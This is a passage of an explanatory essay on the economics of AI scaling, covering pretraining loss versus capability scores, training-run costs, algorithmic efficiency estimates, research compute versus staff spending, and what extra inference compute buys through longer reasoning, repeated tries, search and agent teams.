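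Loss also misses whatever developers add after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high marks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models before this stage, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. (The losses are lower than in the worked example because they come from different text, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

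| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these models, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose without a lower loss across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with a loss of 0.279 each.

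Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. This suggests that a formula for pretraining loss covers only about half of what a developer's money buys, though Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to closed models.

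No leading developer has published a law for reinforcement learning comparable to Chinchilla's for pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted S-shaped curves, in which performance levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. But their curves apply only to particular recipes and sets of problems. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trains on thousands of separate task environments. The gain from another chip-hour surely depends on how good those environments are, so an outsider can't calculate it from a published formula.

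### Fifteen points for ten times the compute

A cruder approach skips loss and relates training compute directly to the ECI. The relation is roughly log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity of 6.5:

$$\Delta \text{ECI} = 6.5 \times \ln\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)$$

Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds 15 points, and doubling it adds 4.5. Strictly, 6.5 is a semi-elasticity, because it relates a proportional change in compute to a change in points. The figure applies only if the developer's methods stay the same.

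The slope of 6.5 depends on where Epoch placed its two reference models on the scale. Epoch set them 20 points apart. If it had set them 40 points apart, the slope would be 13 and ten times as much compute would add 30 points. Either way, the slope implies that getting from the lower model's level to the higher one's takes about 22 times as much compute.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. On this slope, that growth would add 10.5 points a year. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose somewhat faster, from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or 13 points a year. Methods must have changed as well, because Epoch AI finds that the growth of the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and steady growth in compute with a fixed slope can't produce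 a jump like that. The ratio of the two rates, about four-fifths, is therefore not a reliable estimate of compute's share of the progress.

### What the largest runs cost

The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, it would take 347 million chip-hours, which would cost about $590 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025 and $820 million at the price of March 2026. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Costs grew more slowly than compute because each generation of chips did more work per dollar.

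Training compute figures for recent models are unreliable because developers keep them secret. Grok 4 is the largest known run, but there may have been larger ones that nobody has disclosed. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* gives a typical outside guess for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed, the run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 × 10^26 if it used a less precise number format, which the chips process twice as fast. Neither the number of chips nor the duration is public.

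In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. At the March 2026 price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that because McCandlish said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

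This fits badly with the fivefold trend. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, roughly fifty times McCandlish's limit. Another developer may have trained a model that large, or the trend may have broken. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Since most research compute goes to work other than final runs, a company with $160 million might not have been able to produce the same model.

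### The fall in loss in 2026

In Pachocki's figures, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. By November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Because there are so few models, METR's range for that speedup is wide, from four to ten times.

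Under the older curves, by contrast, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the one before. If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the re-fitted formula predicts that the removable part of the loss shrinks by about 25% a year. The formula describes one training recipe on one kind of text, and a better recipe or better data moves the whole curve down, so the mismatch doesn't refute it. But a curve fitted in 2022 can't be expected to give the loss of a 2026 model from its compute alone.

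It is also unclear how much compute the fall was worth, because the loss floor is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of loss as a measure. If the removable loss on OpenAI's code responds to compute as it does in the re-fitted formula, going from 0.904 to 0.761 is worth about 2.6 times the compute with a floor of zero and 35 times with a floor of 0.6.

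Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. But the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. The models also split text into tokens differently, which can shift the figures. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity all at once.

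Anthropic's pretraining losses help to choose between these readings. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, released them in reply to Pachocki. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250, for a newly released model, to 0.225, for Anthropic's best internal one. That is 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times the early rate. So pretraining seems to have sped up at both companies, but much of OpenAI's sevenfold speedup looks like catching up, as gw suggests. According to METR, capability as measured by the ECI showed no acceleration of similar size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on AI development.

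### Do the returns diminish?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argued that the scaling laws show how badly AI scales. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures loss, and customers pay for what a model can do. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which GPT-4, at 0.91, could not do. The same objection applies to points on the ECI. Each additional point takes the same multiple of compute, but the value to a customer may rise faster than the compute required.

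Cunningham's slope implies that, with methods held fixed, each additional point takes about 17% more training compute. If each point makes a model's work more than 17% more valuable, its value grows faster than the cost of training, even though the score rises only with the logarithm of compute. At roughly 5 points for each doubling of METR's time horizon, one point lengthens the horizon by about 15%. If customers paid in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete, value would therefore grow slightly more slowly than the cost of compute.

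Customers may well pay more than proportionally for a model that can complete longer tasks. A model that can finish a five-day job by itself is worth more than one that can do five separate one-day jobs if somebody would otherwise have to divide up the work, check each piece and fit the pieces together. But a customer whose longest task takes an hour gains nothing from a model that can complete week-long tasks. Whether more training compute brings diminishing returns in money depends on how many customers have long tasks to hand over, which no scaling law can predict.

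## How far do better algorithms improve the rate, and what do they cost?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million of rented chip-hours, and a year later somebody reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and at the same chip price the cost falls to about $333,000. A developer who still spends $1 million gets a model that would have cost $3 million with the old methods. Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", which for this $1 million model is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

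"Algorithmic" is a loose label, because the gain can come from better training text as well as a better network or training method. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### How fast efficiency improves

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of three each year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly untrue and could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

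Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons, which grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Within two families of open-weight models, where the methods stayed the same, 1% more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. This implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold, which leaves 3.5-fold for algorithms, with an interval from 2 to 37. This estimate covers some of the gains from reinforcement learning, which the 2024 estimate excludes, but two model families are limited evidence for it.

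Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the rate for the whole training process is about tenfold a year. His 80% range is 2 to 50, and he cautions that the figure is a rough guess. He had also led *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where three methods of estimating the rate gave central figures of 6, 10 and 20. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

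The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute to date, and finds that the compute needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of these models' developers may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Since the usual count leaves out the compute used for the teacher, the savings that followers get from distillation tell us little about the compute needed to reach a capability first.

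Small samples also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

### Larger budgets gain more

All these estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies at every budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period. Their baseline was an LSTM, an older kind of network since replaced by the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but several of the improvements overlap. Including other researchers' estimates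 for what they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, or only 1.5-fold a year over eleven years.

The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and for a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach's team extrapolated this to the budgets of 2023:

- Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer saves a factor of 352.
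- Choosing model size and training text in Chinchilla's proportions saves a further 3.7.
- The remaining improvements save 2.6.

Together, the algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. These totals are uncertain because they rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. The pattern of larger savings at larger scale is more credible, and it implies that a new method is worth more to a company with a large cluster than to one with a small budget. If compute stopped growing, some of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop too.

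The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no annual progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, but 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated a rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed.

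### A check against observed progress

If better algorithms simply multiply training compute, the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute applies to gains from both algorithms and compute. A fivefold yearly increase in compute then adds 10.5 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Points from algorithms | Points from compute | Sum |
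|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.8 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 3.5-fold | 8.1 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 10-fold | 15.0 | 10.5 | 25 |

Every sum is too high, most likely because it assumes too much growth in compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and no developer has disclosed a run larger than Grok 4's. To produce 14 points, algorithms would need to improve 8.6-fold a year if training compute didn't grow at all, but only 1.7-fold if it grew fivefold a year. Most of the disagreement between the published estimates falls within that range.

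The slope may also be too steep. It comes from a regression across models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Unless the regression separates the two, the slope includes some of the gain from algorithms, and the sum counts that gain twice. With a slope of 5.2, threefold algorithmic progress and fivefold compute growth would add up to exactly 14. Methods that work better at scale also cause double counting, because part of their gain appears only when compute grows.

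Reasoning models make the mismatch worse. Some of their points come from computing for longer before they answer, and training compute doesn't include that extra computation. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, which is less than the gain that fivefold growth in compute alone should have produced.

### What it costs to find a better algorithm

Experiments and other research runs took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a $1 million final run comes with $9 million of other research runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models.

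Experiments cost so much partly because small ones can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach's results suggest that other ideas look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, so a developer that tests ideas only on small models may discard the best ones. Better data costs money too. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

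Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of time horizons. When they add human researchers to the model, horizon growth still falls by about 45%. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they expect models to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast depends on the assumption about compute, which rules out AI researchers making up for a shortage of it.

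### What salaries can buy

Salaries are the smaller part of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI took similar figures from the accounts of two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on all its staff in the first half of 2025.

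If a company divides its budget well, each input's share of the cost equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If a third of the budget goes to staff and the rest to compute, 10% more researchers would add about 3.3% to research effort, and 10% more compute would add about 6.7%. An actor with plenty of money but no access to chips could therefore hire a famous team and still get little research done. A recruit who already knows a rival's method is a partial exception, because the rival has already paid for the experiments.

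These elasticities hold only for small changes. If a company doubles its staff but can't get more chips, the result depends on how well people can substitute for compute. More researchers might design better experiments and waste fewer chip-hours, or they might spend the extra hours waiting for time on the same cluster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies minimise their costs, the way they respond reveals the elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

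$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses *σ*% more compute per employee. If *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. If *σ* is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, and extra staff are useless without extra compute.

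Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. When they replaced raw research compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of an operation halves while the largest run grows fivefold, a full-sized experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Companies kept buying more compute per employee even as these experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without the compute.

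Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. It also means the second regression uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so the result near zero may reflect the data more than how research works. They concede that this estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since it dropped to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

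Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges the possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model of AI-driven research.

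### Laboratories as their own customers

AI agents now do some of this research, and unlike human researchers they need chips for their own reasoning as well as for experiments. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median was close to zero in February. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled roughly every month.

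OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the level, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The agents' working time, which is easier to interpret, was below the human researchers' before June but had reached 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday by mid-August.

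Research output has risen by less than this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but they had more compute. People had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

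A laboratory can't sell the chip-hours it gives to its own researchers. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025 and earned $4.5 billion in revenue from it, or $1.67 for each dollar. At that ratio, an H100-hour that costs $2.35 to rent brings in $3.92. If the company can rent another chip to serve customers, using this one for research costs it $2.35 an hour. If every provider has sold out, it costs $3.92 in lost sales. If the chip would otherwise be idle, it costs little more than the electricity.

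The return on research comes later and is much harder to predict, but it grows with the size of the company. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. A discovery that made all of this compute and infrastructure 1% more efficient would save about $400 million a year, about as much as Anthropic would earn by selling 100 million chip-hours at $3.92. The same discovery would save only $10,000 for a company that spends $1 million on compute. This helps explain why the largest developers keep so much compute for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute, 50% more than it spent on serving customers.

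Compute also moves easily between research projects. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August for security reasons, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. A rule that blocks one use of a chip therefore may not free it for customers, because researchers have other experiments waiting.

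Heavy use of AI in research need not speed up progress by the same amount. OpenAI expects its research to speed up by less than its figures for agent use, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Many of its staff think agents are meaningfully accelerating their work, but their impressions are weaker evidence than a measured rate of progress.

As agents take over more of the work, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other obstacles shrink. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers must still wait for chips to test their ideas, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same speed.

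## What does spending more compute at the moment of use buy?

With inference-time scaling, a developer or customer gets better work from a finished model by spending more compute on each problem. The extra compute can go into longer reasoning, repeated attempts, a guided search or a team of agents.

### Longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate steps before answering lets it do more arithmetic, build on earlier steps, correct mistakes and change its approach. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to use these longer outputs well.

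OpenAI published the first widely discussed curves of performance against inference compute when it announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024. It removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads the axis as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80%, or roughly nine percentage points per doubling of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that brute-force repetition produces curves of a similar shape, so the chart alone can't show that reasoning is more efficient than repetition.

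Training a model to reason can improve its results with the same number of tokens, and it can also let the model benefit from using more. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates these two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Ord, the author, assumes it was built from. On difficult mathematics problems, the newer model scored 6 points higher with the same number of tokens, and another 28 points higher with up to 30 times as many. Longer reasoning therefore produced 82% of the gain. On two other tests, it produced 63% and 92%. The comparison covers only one early reasoning model and its assumed predecessor, so the shares may be different today.

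### Many tries at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For *p* = 2%:

| Tries | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.98^10 | 18.3% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.98^100 | 86.7% |

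If each try costs $1 and succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, a buyer who stops at the first success pays an average of $1/*p* = $50 per solved problem.

But the buyer can stop at a correct answer only if they can recognise it. Someone with 100 answers and no way to tell them apart has to pick one at random, and is right 2% of the time, the same as with one try. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is also the most common one. An imperfect check also limits accuracy. If a test passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, out of 10,000 answers it passes 200 correct and 98 wrong. The first answer to pass is right only two-thirds of the time, however many tries the buyer makes.

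The formula also fails when the tries are correlated, which they usually are because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model has a 4% chance per try on half the problems and can't solve the other half at all. Its average is still 2%, but 100 tries solve 49% of the problems instead of the 87% the formula gives, and no number of tries can solve more than half.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model up to 250 tries at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. The share of issues solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. Five tries solved 30%, which beat single tries by GPT-4o (24%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (27%) at less than a third of the cost. Extra tries helped less than they would have if every issue had been equally hard, in which case five would have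 solved 58% and 250 practically all of them.

Repeated tries helped much less where no automatic check was available. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown's team raised the number of tries by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold increase in compute. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method of choosing a final answer was right on only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%.

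In 2026, models still sometimes failed to select a correct answer they had written. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that wrote three programs for each task and then judged which was best. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55, fewer than the 66 it solved with a single answer. In most of the cases where a correct program was lost, the judging step returned no valid choice. Running the programs on the examples printed in each task and submitting the one that passed the most raised the total to 87 and cost less than using the judge.

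### Search with a checker

Repeating a whole attempt wastes compute if the mistake came early. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 67.6% of the time. The whole proof succeeds in 2% of tries, so the model must write about 50 proofs, or 500 steps, to get a correct one. If a checker can test each step before the model goes on, the model needs about 15 steps. This is the best case, since a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

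Search methods apply the same idea to less certain problems. A game-playing program can explore several moves, estimate how promising each resulting position is, and spend more compute on the best ones. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) studied this kind of search in the board game Hex. For weaker players, about 40 times more search could replace ten times more training. Near perfect play, search became more valuable because larger networks alone could not reach the top level. "Tree of Thoughts" searches over lines of reasoning in a similar way, and its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of branches it explored.

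### Teams of agents

Agents can also share what they find while they work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours: all working alone, all in one team, or in ten separate teams of ten. The agents used a small open-weight Qwen model on 12 automatically scored tasks, such as writing fast chip code and formalising proofs. Team members posted notes to a shared forum, and the scorer selected the best result.

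If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* results is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where *a* is 0 for one result, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a graph, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

- For 100 agents working alone, the expected best is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7.
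- For ten teams of ten, it is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1.

The formula predicts a 13% gain from using teams, and Wang et al. measured 17%. A single team of 100 agents produces only one result, so it gains nothing from picking the best. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks that tested both, and beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The formula is less accurate when scores are far from normally distributed, and on three tasks it was wrong about whether teams would help or hurt.

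How the agents were organised mattered more than how long they ran. Extending a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score on the graph task by only 0.7 points, while using a team of two for 6 hours raised it by 5.4. Teams did worse when one agent assigned the work.

At equal cost, the Qwen teams beat five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. The comparison probably favors the Qwen teams, because Wang and colleagues priced them by chip time but priced GPT-5.6-sol by the token, and the token price includes OpenAI's margin.

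### Recent curves of capability against spending

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising agents' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times as many tokens therefore made the time horizon seven times as long, an elasticity of about 0.65. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for training compute was 0.45, though they used different tasks and a different success rate.

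Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. Over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a test with a small budget understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. No model completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

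More compute did not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the source of these findings, suggests one reason to be careful with the steepest curves. In many runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct and could try again. A hacker can get such feedback by seeing whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking about a symptom can't tell the model whether its answer is correct.

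On *BixBench3* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 across models, and the most expensive model did not get the best score. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found that low and medium reasoning effort both scored 91.6% on one benchmark, although medium effort cost roughly twice as much.

A buyer who wants better results can also switch to a stronger model, and this is sometimes the better deal. Yang and colleagues compared the options on 60 mathematics problems:

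| Option | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | 5.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | 17.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | 10.3 cents |

Using more compute on the cheap model raised its score by 10 points for an extra 12.5 cents, while switching to Opus added 18 points for an extra 5.2 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, about half as high, the three answers and the judge would cost 8.8 cents in total, a little less than Opus. The cheap model solved 99% of programming tasks with a single answer, so more compute could improve almost nothing there.

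### Trading training for inference

These results suggest that a developer could train a smaller model and make up the difference at inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much of one kind of compute could replace the other while keeping performance the same:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per use | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
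| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel tries | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row covers only coding and formal mathematics, and it extends the fitted curves far beyond the data. If the buyer can test only a few candidates, extra inference stops substituting for training much sooner. In the coding data, about 28 times more inference replaced ten times more training, after which further samples brought no improvement.

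*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a similar rate. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000. The paper describes this as a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. The gap in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters and so do less arithmetic per token.

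Whether it is worth saving on training by spending more on inference depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on training a model that completes a task for 10 cents, or $10 million on one that needs 25 times as much inference and so costs $2.50 per task. The second model saves $90 million on training but costs $2.40 more per task, so the larger training run costs less overall above 37.5 million tasks.

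Developers with many customers therefore have a reason to use more compute in training so that the model needs less each time it is used. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut inference compute at least tenfold, for example by training a smaller model on far more text. For this reason, widely sold models are likely to be cheap to run, while the companies that sell them can use much more compute per problem for their own research.

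### Is the cost a lasting burden?

In October 2025, Ord argued that the shift towards longer reasoning would impose a lasting cost. If a good answer needs 30 times as much inference, the provider has to pay for that inference with every answer, whereas the cost of training can be spread over more customers.

He also argued that developers were running out of alternatives that use less compute. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Scaling reinforcement learning had looked attractive because it began at perhaps 1% of pretraining compute, so a tenfold increase added only 9% to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

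Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applies the argument to agents, using METR's curves of time horizon against dollars. Ord estimates from the curves that GPT-5 needed a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and about $240 for a two-hour one. These figures are rough because METR estimated GPT-5's token costs from those of o1. They are also spending limits, and many tasks cost less.

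A rising cost per task does not by itself prove Ord's point, because a week's work takes more tokens than an hour's even if the model is no less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

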